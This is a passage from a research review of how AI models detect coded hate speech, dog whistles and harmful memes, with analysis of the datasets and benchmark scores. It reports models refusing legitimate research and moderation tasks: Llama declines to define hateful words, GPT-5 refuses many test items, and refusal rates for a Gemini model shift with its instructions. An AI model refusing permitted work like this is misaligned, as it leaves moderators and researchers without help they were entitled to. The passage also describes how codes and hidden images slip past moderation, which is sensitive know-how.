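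Some denials are true. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn posted a comment online in support of an artist whose mural was due for removal. The mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a familiar antisemitic image. Saul at first agreed with those who thought Corbyn must have recognised the image. She became uncertain after finding that very many of her British friends had not recognised it and were sceptical when she pointed it out. A specialist who knew the code and much of the context couldn't tell whether Corbyn had recognised it, so a classifier given only the comment is unlikely to.

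Saul's 2018 chapter gives a clearer example of innocent use. The philosopher Jason Stanley had argued that "welfare" has come to suggest that Black people are lazy, and that a speaker cannot cancel this suggestion. Saul imagines a Black speaker telling a left-wing Black audience about a mother who lived on welfare while studying engineering, and whose degree then got the family out of poverty. The word carries no such suggestion there. Blocklists have the same flaw as the theory Saul criticises, because they treat the second meaning as present in every use. People also cannot always choose another word. George Soros's name is a common antisemitic dog whistle, but people also need to use it to discuss his activities.

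Pictures raise much the same problems, with one exception. Saul and Drainville describe "illusion diffusion" images, which contain a second picture or message that most people see only from a distance or through narrowed eyes. Painters have made double images for centuries, but software now makes them easy to produce. The group WLM Michigan used one on digital billboards near Detroit to get its message past the billboard company's staff. Viewers need the right distance rather than background knowledge to see the message, and the maker can't plausibly claim that it got there by accident. Saul and Drainville think such images are very likely to get past automated moderation, though they report no test. Checking a small or blurred copy of each picture might catch many of them, but it wouldn't help with pictures that depend on background knowledge, such as the egg dumplings.

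### Explaining a known code

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of over 300 dog whistles and asked a language model for their covert meanings. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's answers improved when the prompt gave more help, such as a definition of a dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked the model to produce dog whistles and checked its answers against the glossary. This tests what a model has picked up in training, not whether it would find new codes, since an answer counts only if the glossary already contains it. They checked by hand whether the model recognized dog whistles in real posts, but used only five examples and called for a larger study.

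De Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynistic Incels. They then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define 300 in-group words from each forum, and had human experts grade the definitions.

With only the word and an explanation of what in-group language is, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. With full instructions and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. Ten posts helped less with Stormfront, where 73.5% of the definitions were correct. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which context doesn't explain. When Llama 3.3 translated a post ending in "KLASP", it expanded the acronym as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount" instead of "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". The guess has roughly the right tone but loses the reference to the Ku Klux Klan, which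 a moderator would need.

Examples can also mislead. As a coded word, "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten sample posts were about actual helicopters. In a few cases the model refused to define a word because it was hateful, mostly when the prompt did not explain that the work was research.

A model can often explain a code if someone supplies enough examples of its use. These are easy to collect from a forum full of them, but a platform that finds a code in a single meme has no comparable set of examples to give the model.

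### Recognising a code in use

In a second test, de Kock and colleagues asked seven models whether a word was in-group language. They used a statistical method to choose 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral researchers in sociology then judged whether seeing someone use each word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the community. The sociologists accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

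The best model, again Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues conclude that models do better on Incels, but they also note that the two test sets are balanced differently. A filter that accepted every word would score about 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront, so the Stormfront result is more impressive. Many Incels words are also easy to spot, because 570 of them contain one of seven common parts, such as "-cel" or "-maxx". Without those words, the best Incels score falls to 71.0%.

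This test doesn't address the problem of the graduation year, and neither does a related one in which models picked the in-group words out of a post. The researchers labelled words rather than individual uses of them, so "apache" counts as in-group language even in a post about helicopters.

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, did label individual uses. Two annotators read 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, judged from context whether each contained a coded expression, and marked the exact words. About 45% of the posts did, partly because the researchers had deliberately searched for likely codes. Most of the collection is probably not hateful. It covers any indirect way of hiding a sensitive meaning, including the spellings and emojis with which TikTok users avoid moderation. An emoji sequence of that kind hides its meaning mainly from software, while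 a dog whistle hides it from other people. (Users can also put codes into requests to video generators, a problem for the audit discussed later.)

The researchers classified codes by how a reader recovers the meaning. Their 11 classes include sound-alike substitution, emojis and formal ciphers. One subtype uses a harmless phrase, such as "Keep Yourself Safe", that has the same initials as a phrase moderators would remove. They added the classification to prompts for three models and compared the results with those from prompts that contained an older classification or none.

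| Model | Macro-F1, no classification | Macro-F1, new classification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.839 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.822 |

GPT-5.4 found 48% of the marked expressions without the classification and 62% with it, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. In a collection of 1,737 expressions, that means about 240 more codes found and 230 more false alarms. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with two of the older classifications than with none. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest this is because those two cover too few kinds of code.

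A correct detection doesn't show that a post is harmful, because the same tricks let vulnerable people discuss sensitive subjects and abusive users escape moderation. Firoozfar and colleagues want a separate model or a person to judge the intent and the target. Their method is better suited to an early stage that passes posts on for review than to deciding which posts to delete.

Chinese restaurant reviews provide a test on harmless material. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Google Maps reviews in which Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints from outsiders. In the title's example, a reviewer writes "newspaper eat" in English because the Chinese for those words, *bao chi*, sounds like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") spoken quickly. The dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain coded language.

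Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, at 0.78, while two small open models scored 0.56 and 0.46. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models would do in practice, where coded reviews are much rarer. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%.

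The prompt also affects accuracy here. Firoozfar and colleagues tested their three models on 800 of these reviews, about half of them coded. GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time without a classification in the prompt and 70% with theirs, which they had not adapted to Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 72% to 81%. All these models are older than today's best, so current scores may well be higher.

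Wan and colleagues also asked models to predict how many stars each reviewer had given, which shows whether missing a code affects understanding of the whole text. They compared the original coded reviews with versions that replaced each code with its meaning. The replacement reduced mean squared error from 1.90 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models, and from 0.68 to 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, close to its 0.52 on reviews without codes. Much of these two models' difficulty was that they didn't know what the codes meant. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing (0.80 before and 0.82 after), although its error on uncoded reviews was only 0.47, so something else about the coded reviews must have made them difficult for it.

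### Finding a new code

Of the 184 different codes in the Chinese reviews, 111 appear only once. Wan and colleagues built the collection by searching for a list of known codes, adding any new ones they found in the results, and repeating the search until they found no more. They acknowledge that this method misses codes that never appear in a dictionary or alongside a term that does. The models' scores therefore measure performance on the kind of code that such a search can find.

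The statistical method of de Kock and colleagues comes closer to real discovery because it picks out words by how a community uses them, without a list of codes. Experts confirmed 46% of its candidates on Incels and 13% on Stormfront. The researchers had lowered the threshold to collect wrong answers for their tests, so a stricter one should raise these rates. The method needs years of posts from a known community and a specialist to interpret the results.

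Firoozfar and colleagues tested two conventional text classifiers on keywords absent from their training data. Each was right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "not coded". The language models were right 77% to 84% of the time on the same posts, but many of those codes may have been in their training data. A fair test would use codes that people invented after a model's training ended, and none of these studies did that.

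### Giving a meme classifier the missing knowledge

Zhu's web labels named the people and things in a meme without giving their background. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KID*, supply that background with a second model. Their system works as follows:

1. A large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, describes the meme. Directly after each important person, object or phrase, it inserts a short note in brackets. For a certain cartoon frog, the note might read "an internet meme symbol often used by far-right groups".
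2. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the picture, the meme's text and the annotated description.
3. The smaller model learns two tasks together. One part writes the label as a sentence, such as "This meme is harmful", and the other gives each label a probability. Training minimises the sum of their errors.
4. For a new meme, Gemini writes a new description, and the part that gives probabilities makes the decision.

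On the 1,000 memes in the Hateful Memes test set, KID reached an AUROC of 0.932 and an accuracy of 85.4%. Both are higher than any other system's score in the previous section, and the accuracy is slightly above the 84.7% that Facebook's trained annotators achieved.

The notes account for only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Ordinary training of the smaller model gave 78.6% accuracy, and adding the part that gives probabilities raised it to 83.9%. With a plain description and no notes, accuracy was 83.4%. With two notes per meme, it was 85.4%, or about 20 more memes classified correctly per 1,000 than with the plain description. The gain from the notes over the version without any description held up across three training runs (p = 0.012).

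Background knowledge made a much bigger difference on Bengali memes. One meme mocks "Ghotis", people from West Bengal, for ringing and hanging up to save money even though they use Jio, a company famous for free calls. To understand the insult, a model has to know both the company and the regional stereotype that Ghotis are stingy. Accuracy on the Bengali collection rose from 76.1% with plain descriptions to 90.3% with notes, as one would expect if a lack of knowledge was the main problem there.

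The results are less consistent than Li and colleagues suggest. They report consistent improvements on all their tasks with more than two categories, but on HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19, accuracy improved while macro-F1 was 65.5, below the earlier best of 69.7. The HarMeme test set contains only 124 memes. For the yes-or-no tasks, the headline scores use whichever number of notes worked best on each dataset. More notes did not always give better results, and on Hateful Memes, five were hardly more useful than none.

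A more serious doubt is that Gemini's notes may give the smaller model the answer. With a few examples in its prompt, Gemini alone classified 85.3% of the Hateful Memes correctly, and KID's lead over it is less than one meme in 1,000. In another example, smiling women stand in a kitchen above the words "natural habitat". The note calls the phrase "a dehumanizing metaphor" and mentions the stereotype it activates. This is more than background knowledge, since it provides most of the answer and the smaller model only has to repeat it. Li and colleagues say that writing the notes involves no decision about the label. That is formally true, but a note like this can still pass on Gemini's judgement. On the Bengali memes, KID beats Gemini's 85.4% by about five points, so copying can't fully explain its accuracy there.

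Li and colleagues also found that the position of the notes mattered. Moving them from beside each item to a glossary at the end lowered macro-F1 by 2.7 to 3.6 points on four datasets. Part of the difficulty was apparently connecting a fact with the thing it explains. The next section covers other failures to combine parts that a model understands.

Notes of this kind also don't show whether a symbol is being used innocently or as code. The remark about the frog and far-right groups would be just as true of a harmless joke that used the same frog. The smaller model has to learn from its training examples when the association matters, or it will treat every image of the frog as suspect.

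### Do lists go stale, and do they teach the codes?

Two objections to any list of codes are that people will replace the codes on it and that it will teach them to new users. The first is partly right. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised "life cycle" in which a code's benefit to its users and its deniability change over time. Once everyone recognises a code, it no longer hides anything. Wan and colleagues observe that funny or memorable codes spread widely and become less useful for concealment, while obscure ones stay hidden but are hard even for insiders to read. Their own data end in 2022, so they don't cover codes that appeared later.

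Yet many codes last. Neo-Nazis still use 88 long after newspapers and philosophers have explained it, perhaps because signalling membership matters to them as much as secrecy, and because the number remains deniable. New codes also reuse the parts and methods of old ones. The seven word parts on Incels would help a model guess at future coinages, and 15% of the expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues marked combine two or more known methods. Similarly, when De Kock and colleagues continued training a language model on Incels posts, its macro-F1 at grading radical texts rose from 56.9 to 62.1. Most of those texts were jihadist or alt-right, so memorised incel slang can hardly explain the gain.

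The objection therefore applies most strongly to fixed blocklists. A system that looks up recent posts or, like KID, gets notes from a large model can keep up better, but Li and colleagues admit that the model's notes may be wrong or incomplete for very new or obscure references.

Firoozfar and colleagues acknowledge that detailed explanations of coded language could help people evade moderation, so they use mostly well-known examples and describe the most sensitive ones only in general terms. De Kock and colleagues release their word lists and models only to verified researchers. These precautions seem sensible for new codes, but they matter less for 88, because its users already know what it means, while moderators, teachers and parents may not.

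Publicity may even counter covert dog whistles. The Horton advertisement lost some of its effect once people started discussing race, and Mendelberg found in experiments that openly racial advertisements did not have the same effect as implicit ones. But this depends on the audience rejecting open racism. Saul originally thought audiences would reject an explicitly racist dog whistle, but after Donald Trump's election she wrote that she was no longer at all convinced.

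## Do models join what they see to what they read?

Li and colleagues' glossary test suggested that a model can have the right fact and still fail to connect it with the rest of a meme. Researchers can't distinguish this failure from ignorance with most datasets, because each meme has a single label. Two datasets from 2026 make the distinction easier. H-VLI has separate labels for the text, the image and the pair, while MuPHI contains only memes that should need no specialist knowledge.

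### Eight patterns in H-VLI

Sun and colleagues group H-VLI's eight label patterns into three levels of difficulty. In the table, 1 means hateful and 0 means not hateful.

| Text alone | Image alone | Pair | Share of items | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.9% | Easy |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.5% | Easy |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12.0% | Easy |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.1% | Easy |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% | Normal |
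| 0 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | Normal |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.2% | Hard |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.7% | Hard |

In an easy item, the pair is hateful if either part is, and harmless if neither is. In a normal item, one part is hateful but the other neutralises it, as when someone posts a transphobic meme in order to condemn it. In a hard item, the pair has the opposite label to both parts. Even if the filter from the first section, which checks each part separately, judged every part correctly, it would get only the easy items right and every normal and hard item wrong.

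Of the 169 hard items in the test set, about 100 are harm by combination, which a filter should flag, and the rest are neutralised hate, which it should leave alone. A filter that flagged everything would get about 60% of them right. Sun and colleagues report one accuracy figure for all the hard items, which doesn't show by itself whether a model can detect hidden hatred.

### How the items were made and chosen

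Many of the easy and normal items come from an older collection of tweets. Its makers had searched Twitter for hateful keywords, so almost none of the tweets had harmless text. Sun and colleagues therefore used AI models to write captions for the missing patterns. For harm by combination, they collected stereotypes and metaphors about protected groups, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rephrase them to look harmless, and paired each one at random with an image associated with the group.

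Two of Alibaba's Qwen models labelled the text alone and the image alone. Three human annotators then judged each pair and could see the models' labels and explanations. This could have influenced their answers, but the same annotators agreed with one another about as often when they labelled 500 new items without the models' output.

That agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.59. Sun and colleagues then discarded 2,593 items that had no majority label, and another 276 whose majority label differed from the intended one. Kappa among the remaining items was 0.94, which they present as a sign of quality. But removing disputed items raises agreement almost by definition, and these two steps removed about a third of the usable items. Disputed cases are a large part of the problem with implicit hate. The H-VLI scores measure how models handle cases that are clear to people, and models would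 probably do worse on the discarded items, to the extent that those items have a right answer.

### Judging the parts instead of the pair

Sun and colleagues gave models the six-class task described earlier, in which the model names the type of hate, and a second task in which it only decides whether a pair is hateful.

The six smaller classifiers trained on H-VLI all scored between 30% and 37% on hard items, even though they had seen thousands of examples in the same format during training. MMBT, which processes text and image together, chose the right category for 69% of easy items and 80% of normal ones, but only 33% of hard ones.

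OpenAI's GPT-5, tested zero-shot, got 24.8% of the hard items right in the yes-or-no task, but 69.2% when it had to name the type of hate. The gap is surprising because naming the right type also answers the yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 refused to judge 22% of the test items in each task, and Sun and colleagues left these out of its scores. In the naming task, it refused 78 of the 169 hard items and got 63 of the other 91 right. Counting refusals as failures lowers its score on these items to 37% and its yes-or-no score to about 17%, so the gap between the tasks is smaller but still large. GPT-5-mini, which refused nothing, scored 12.4% and 49.1% on the two tasks.

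Both models evidently had the information needed for many of these items and could combine the parts. Perhaps the list of categories led them to check which group a post might be attacking, while the question without the list led them to check for open abuse. Sun and colleagues don't explain the gap, and each score comes from a single run. If further runs confirm the gap, a platform could improve its results by asking for the type of hate and then ignoring the type.

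On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5-mini scored 95% on easy items, 32% on normal ones and 12% on hard ones, similar to the filter that judges each part separately. It got only 21 hard items right, so it caught at most 21 of the roughly 100 cases in which the harm comes from the combination of parts.

GPT-4o, an older model, had a different weakness, which was false alarms. It flagged 61% of the normal items, all of which are harmless, and its 61.5% on the hard items is no better than flagging everything. But it missed only 26 of the 462 hateful pairs in the whole test set. Even if all 26 were harm by combination, it caught at least 73% of that kind. GPT-4o often detected when two harmless parts made a hateful whole, but it was much worse at recognizing when one part made the other harmless.

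### Prosecutor, defender and judge

To improve on these results, Sun and colleagues designed ARCADE, which puts each post through a small trial:

1. A model acting as prosecutor scans the post for open signs of hate, such as slurs and threats.
2. If it finds any, it makes an accusation, a model acting as defender replies once, and a judge decides.
3. If it finds none, it looks again for stereotypes, coded references and metaphors. If there is still nothing to report, the post is passed as harmless without a debate.
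4. Otherwise the prosecutor and defender argue for up to three rounds before the judge decides.

Qwen3-VL-Plus always plays both the prosecutor, who presumes guilt, and the defender, who presumes innocence. The model being tested plays the judge and is instructed to call the post hateful if any accusation is still credible after the defence.

In one example, the text "weeds in the white roses again" accompanies a picture of happy people. On its own, GPT-4o interpreted the text only as a remark about flowers. In the trial, the prosecutor argued that the weeds stood for the non-white people in the picture, and GPT-4o, as judge, agreed.

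The table gives accuracy in the yes-or-no task for each model alone and then as judge.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.9% → 94.4% | 31.8% → 72.6% | 12.4% → 61.8% | 67.6% → 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 93.6% → 92.6% | 50.7% → 87.2% | 24.8% → 69.1% | 74.3% → 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% → 89.6% | 39.5% → 77.1% | 61.5% → 78.8% | 76.4% → 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% → 87.5% | 61.3% → 74.0% | 78.1% → 79.4% | 81.9% → 83.0% |

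The trial's most reliable gain is on normal items, where the defender can point out that a post quotes hatred to reject it. On hard items, the gain is very large for the two GPT-5 models but tiny for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the naming task, the trial raised the number of hard items GPT-5 got right from 63 to 97, because it cut refusals from 78 to 21. GPT-5's accuracy on the hard items it did answer fell from 69.2% to 65.5%.

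All four models lost some accuracy on easy items. GPT-4o's detection rate over the whole test set also fell, from 94% to 86%, because the defender won some cases it should have lost. Sun and colleagues call the loss on easy items marginal and note that it shrinks with stronger models. The loss might matter more to a platform, since most of its posts are easy. If normal and hard items made up only a few percent of a feed, GPT-4o would make more mistakes with the trial than without it, and each post would take several model calls instead of one.

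It is also unclear how much the debate itself contributes. The prosecutor is told to look for stereotypes, metaphors and dog whistles, while the models working alone received only a definition of hate speech and a request to classify the post. Sun and colleagues don't test a single prompt with the prosecutor's checklist, which might achieve much of the gain with far less computation. They show that the judge's strength matters more than the advocates'. A weak judge hearing strong advocates got 70.3% of the categories right, compared with 73.8% for a strong judge hearing weak ones.

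The first scan also raises a doubt about the dataset. In a run with Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role, the prosecutor reported open signs of hate in 61% of the items labelled as harm by combination, although neither part of these items is supposed to be hateful on its own. Either the prosecutor had already combined the parts at this stage, or some of the parts are more hateful than their labels suggest.

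A simulated trial between models can't help when none of them recognizes the reference. One meme from the Hateful Memes dataset uses "the dishwasher" as slang for a woman in a complaint that someone put too much soap in it. The prosecutor model didn't recognize the slang and reported nothing, so the post was cleared before any debate. Models fail on some H-VLI examples because they lack the background knowledge and on others because they don't combine the image and text, and the H-VLI labels don't separate these two kinds of failure.

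### Memes that need no special knowledge

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *MuPHI*, tried to remove background knowledge as a factor. They started with 1,400 pairs of picture descriptions and captions that other researchers had written to test image generators. Each half was meant to be harmless alone, but the combination fell under hate speech, physical harm, pornography or fraud. They dropped descriptions too abstract to draw, such as "a person with dementia", and generated pictures for the rest. The image generator often garbled the captions, so they added the text afterwards with ordinary software. Two annotators checked every meme and could reject it if its meaning was too subjective or depended on a particular culture.

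The MuPHI dataset has 659 harmful memes and 971 harmless ones. Saha and colleagues made the harmless memes by keeping the pictures and replacing the captions. For example, a picture of a person eating with chopsticks counts as hate speech with the caption "strange food tastes", but a similar picture with the caption "lunch break" does not.

Understanding the chopsticks meme still requires knowing the association with East Asia and a common insult about foreign food. Nearly every large model has learned both, so a model that misses the meaning is much more likely to have failed to combine the parts than one that misses a reference to an old television show. The example also shows that the labels can be debatable, since a tourist could post the same words about an unfamiliar dinner without meaning any insult.

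The way the harmless captions were made creates a more serious problem. Saha and colleagues had a model suggest positive phrases and told it to condemn any crime or danger in the picture. A classifier trained on MuPHI could therefore learn that cheerful or responsible captions are harmless, and largely ignore the pictures. Hateful Memes includes copies of memes with the same caption but a new picture, which limits how well a text-only model can do. MuPHI changes only the captions, so it has no such limit.

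This matters less for models tested zero-shot, which could not have learned the pattern from training examples. GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 81.1 out of 100. The open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3, most of them close to the 50 expected from guessing. They flagged 88% to 98% of the harmful memes, but also more than half of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 missed 13 of the 48 harmful memes in the test set and wrongly flagged 5 of the 48 harmless ones.

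With only 96 test memes, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about eight points. It is clearly ahead of the open models, but smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Describing the parts before judging them

To test whether models fail because they overlook part of a meme, Saha and colleagues prompted them to describe the picture and the text separately before giving a verdict. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 47.6 to 75.6 on MuPHI, but its scores on three older sets of memes hardly changed or fell.

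GPT-5.5's score on MuPHI dropped from 81.1 to 77.7 with the new prompt. The model corrected two of its mistakes but missed five harmful memes it had previously caught. Saha and colleagues conclude that separate descriptions mainly cause GPT-5.5 to miss harm that arises from combining image and text. This conclusion is premature, because only seven answers changed and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost half the time.

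In one of the five cases, GPT-5.5 recognised the sexual meaning of the combined picture and text with both prompts. After describing the picture and text separately, it applied a narrower definition of harm and called the meme benign. It identified the references and combined the parts correctly, but then misjudged whether the result was harmful enough to count. More knowledge or better combination of picture and text would not correct this kind of error.

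### Explanations and swap tests

A model can label a post correctly but explain it wrongly. In H-VLI, ARCADE correctly flagged a picture of a camel captioned as something that "certain Muslims" might find appealing, but explained that the post portrayed Muslims as backward. The post actually insinuated bestiality.

Saha and colleagues therefore also scored the models' explanations. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared them with explanations that people had checked and corrected. It rated how well each one identified the relevant details of the picture and text, connected them, and named the harm. The models scored at least 87.5% for describing these details but only 52% to 76% for identifying how the meme caused harm. This is good evidence that seeing the picture and reading the words were not their main difficulty.

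The exact percentages are less certain because a meme can be offensive in more than one way. Saha and colleagues report that their two annotators' explanations were very similar, but both annotators had started from the same machine-written drafts.

Swap tests don't need a written explanation. A model judges a harmful meme and its harmless copy, and Saha and colleagues count how often its two answers differ and how often both are correct. These measures can differ widely, since a model that always reversed the labels would give different answers for every pair but never be correct. Random guessing gets both memes right in 25% of pairs, and a filter that flags every meme never gets both right. The untrained models got both right in at most 35% of pairs.

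That figure may not hold for GPT-5.5, which made 18 mistakes on the main MuPHI test of 48 harmful and 48 harmless memes. If those memes were matched pairs, GPT-5.5 would be right about both memes in at least 30 of the 48 pairs (63%), even if each mistake fell in a different pair.

After training on MuPHI's labels, Qwen2.5-VL was right about both memes in only 21% of the pairs in MuPHI's swap test, although its macro-F1 on the ordinary test was about 90. A model that is right about 90% of individual memes should get both right in at least 80% of pairs, because its mistakes can affect at most 20% of them. The swap test pairs must have been much harder than the ordinary test memes, or the model must have answered under different conditions. Until the cause is known, the swap results for trained models are weak evidence about how well they combine text and images.

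### Training on one dataset and testing on another

If training taught a model to combine pictures with words, the skill should carry over to other memes. Saha and colleagues trained models on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. The datasets were MuPHI, Hateful Memes, the COVID-19 memes from HarMeme, and a companion set of political memes. The table shows macro-F1 for RGCL, which looks up similar memes, and for a general multimodal model trained only on labels.

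| Training data | RGCL, same dataset | RGCL, average of the others | General model, same dataset | General model, average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 90.2 | 37.7 | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Hateful Memes | 58.8 | 31.7 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| COVID-19 memes | 76.2 | 42.6 | 76.9 | 62.7 |
| Political memes | 89.5 | 39.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 |

RGCL's scores drop sharply on unfamiliar datasets. When trained on COVID-19 or political memes, it scored about 20 on MuPHI. Labeling every meme there as harmful would score 33, and a model can score lower than that only by getting more than half its answers wrong. RGCL had probably learned a surface feature that is associated with harmful memes in its training data but with harmless ones in MuPHI.

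After training on MuPHI, the general model scored 32 points lower on the other datasets, as expected if it had learned to recognise MuPHI's positive captions. Its other drops were smaller, and after training on Hateful Memes it scored slightly higher on the other datasets than on Hateful Memes itself. Some of the variation is unrelated to reasoning, because the datasets define harm differently and macro-F1 falls when a threshold that suits one dataset is applied to another.

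This model scored 75 to 78 on MuPHI after training on any of the other three datasets, far above most open models' scores without training. Few of the memes in those datasets resemble MuPHI's, so the training may have helped mainly by reducing the model's tendency to flag everything. In that case, much of the open models' poor performance on MuPHI came from bad calibration rather than an inability to combine text and images.

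### Rewarding the reasoning

Saha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL did worse on MuPHI when they trained it on explanations as well as labels, with a macro-F1 of 78.4 compared with 90.0 for labels alone. One meme it got wrong showed a printer producing $100 bills beneath the words "look like a million bucks". The model described both the image and the text accurately, but then explained that the meme was about "financial empowerment". It had learned the form of an explanation but missed the key inference that the bills were counterfeit.

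Their own method, CHIL, rewards good reasoning instead of giving the model explanations to copy. After ordinary training on labels, the model writes eight answers for each meme, each with a description, an inference and a verdict. A small language model that never sees the picture then checks three things in the written reasoning: whether it connects a specific visual detail with specific words, whether its steps follow from the evidence it has described, and whether the verdict follows from the inference. The total reward is

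R = V + 0.4 × c × Q,

where V is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and Q is the checker's score from 0 to 1. The factor c is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0.25 if it is wrong. A correct answer therefore earns between 1 and 1.4, while a wrong one earns between −1 and −0.9, however well argued. Training makes the answers that score above the average of their group of eight more likely.

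Saha and colleagues applied CHIL to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With MuPHI, the COVID-19 memes or the political memes as training data, scores on unfamiliar datasets rose in all 27 combinations of model, training set and test set, by an average of 2.5 points. This consistency is encouraging, but the 27 results are not independent because they share the same few models and test sets.

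Hateful Memes was the exception. Training on it raised scores on its own test by 8.9 points on average but lowered seven of the nine scores on other datasets. Qwen2.5-VL's score on MuPHI fell from 66.5 to 49.6. Saha and colleagues again suspect that the cause is the dataset's inconsistent labels, which this kind of reward could reinforce.

The reward for reasoning apparently contributed little to the better transfer. Adding the checker to the reward for correct verdicts changed the three models' scores on unfamiliar datasets by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points. It slightly improved their explanations, mainly in identifying the harm. Better explanations could help moderators review decisions, but they aren't evidence that a model will also recognise new kinds of harm.

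### Apple's test and the stronger models

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the leading models on a related problem. Its dataset, made at Apple, pairs each of 8,187 real photographs with a message that a user might send to an AI assistant. In one example, the message "I've always wondered what falling feels like" accompanies a picture of a rooftop. People rated each image, message and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline covers messages that refer to a dangerous subject without harmful intent, such as a question about history.

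Three ratings with three grades each allow 27 combinations, but only 17 occurred. Palaskar and colleagues found that a clearly unsafe text always made the image-text pair unsafe, whereas H-VLI has hundreds of pairs in which a picture neutralises hateful text. This is probably because the two datasets contain different kinds of material. A picture can show that a post is satire, but it rarely makes a request for help with a bombing safe.

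When Palaskar and colleagues released the test in October 2025, the best of 11 models had an F1 of 70.9 at separating unsafe pairs from the rest. In the final version, which covers 17 models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 share the best score, 74.6. The open models scored between 51.9 and 65.7. GPT-4o scored only 54.1, not far above the 49 that a filter would get by flagging everything. The annotators scored 91.0, though this is somewhat generous because each person's rating helped determine the majority answer.

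When an image and its text were each safe but unsafe together, five models were right only 20% to 55% of the time, compared with about 90% when both were unsafe on their own. Palaskar and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of current models. But the dataset probably contains only about 40 pairs that are unsafe only in combination, and the scoring counted "borderline" as wrong when the correct answer was "unsafe".

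Their results on MSTS, an older benchmark of 400 pairs in which safe parts combine into something unsafe, point the other way. The models only had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-5 flagged 90% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 70% and Claude Haiku 4.5 50%. GLM-4.1V, a small open model, flagged 99.5% but had the lowest score on VLSU, where flagging everything doesn't produce a high score. Low detection rates on such pairs are therefore not universal, but a high rate is impressive only if the model doesn't also flag harmless pairs.

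The most direct evidence that models fail to combine images and text is that in 34% of their errors on pairs, they graded both the image and the text correctly when given each separately. Missing knowledge or misread images are unlikely to explain many of these cases. Some may be disagreements over the line between borderline and unsafe, since any two annotators agreed only about 60% of the time on some patterns. Palaskar and colleagues list separate scores for images, texts and pairs for only six models, the newest of which is Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 34% may not apply to GPT-5 or the Claude models.

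They also tried a prompt that made models describe the image and the text before judging the pair. It raised the F1 of GPT-4o and the smallest Qwen model by about nine points but changed the scores of three stronger models by about one point at most. The results for Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-5.5 on MuPHI follow the same pattern. Weaker models seem to benefit from being made to examine both the image and the text, while stronger models seem to do this already and make their mistakes at a later step.

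Heavy over-flagging is also mainly a problem of small open models and GPT-4o. The poor transfer between datasets and the modest gains from CHIL are findings about small models only, as nobody in these studies trained a frontier model. Newer models still have trouble when a pair's meaning differs from that of its parts, as GPT-5 did on H-VLI and GPT-5.5 did, less often, on MuPHI. Both have since been overtaken by models that none of these studies tested. (The same difficulty arises when harmless scenes combine in a video, the subject of the next section.)

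Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *CSR-Bench* that models' safety behaviour can depend on shortcuts in the text or image alone rather than on their combined intent. Instructions can also have a strong effect. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to be harmless, it refused 91% of unsafe requests but also 62% of borderline ones, which it should have answered. When they told it to be helpful, it refused only 10% of the borderline requests, but only 54% of the unsafe ones. The change in instruction made the model more permissive but not much better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

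## Videos whose scenes are harmless one by one

Unlike a meme, which has one picture and a few words, a video has a sequence of scenes and usually speech, music and on-screen text. Suppose someone posts a video that shows a colleague walking into the office and then a skunk. Neither scene is unkind and nobody speaks, but viewers will understand the same insult as in the skunk meme. A system that checks the scenes one at a time will miss the insult, because it comes from showing them together.

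Researchers first tested this kind of video directly in 2026. Before that, they mostly studied videos in which someone says or shows something hateful, partly because those are much easier to find.

### Datasets of hateful videos

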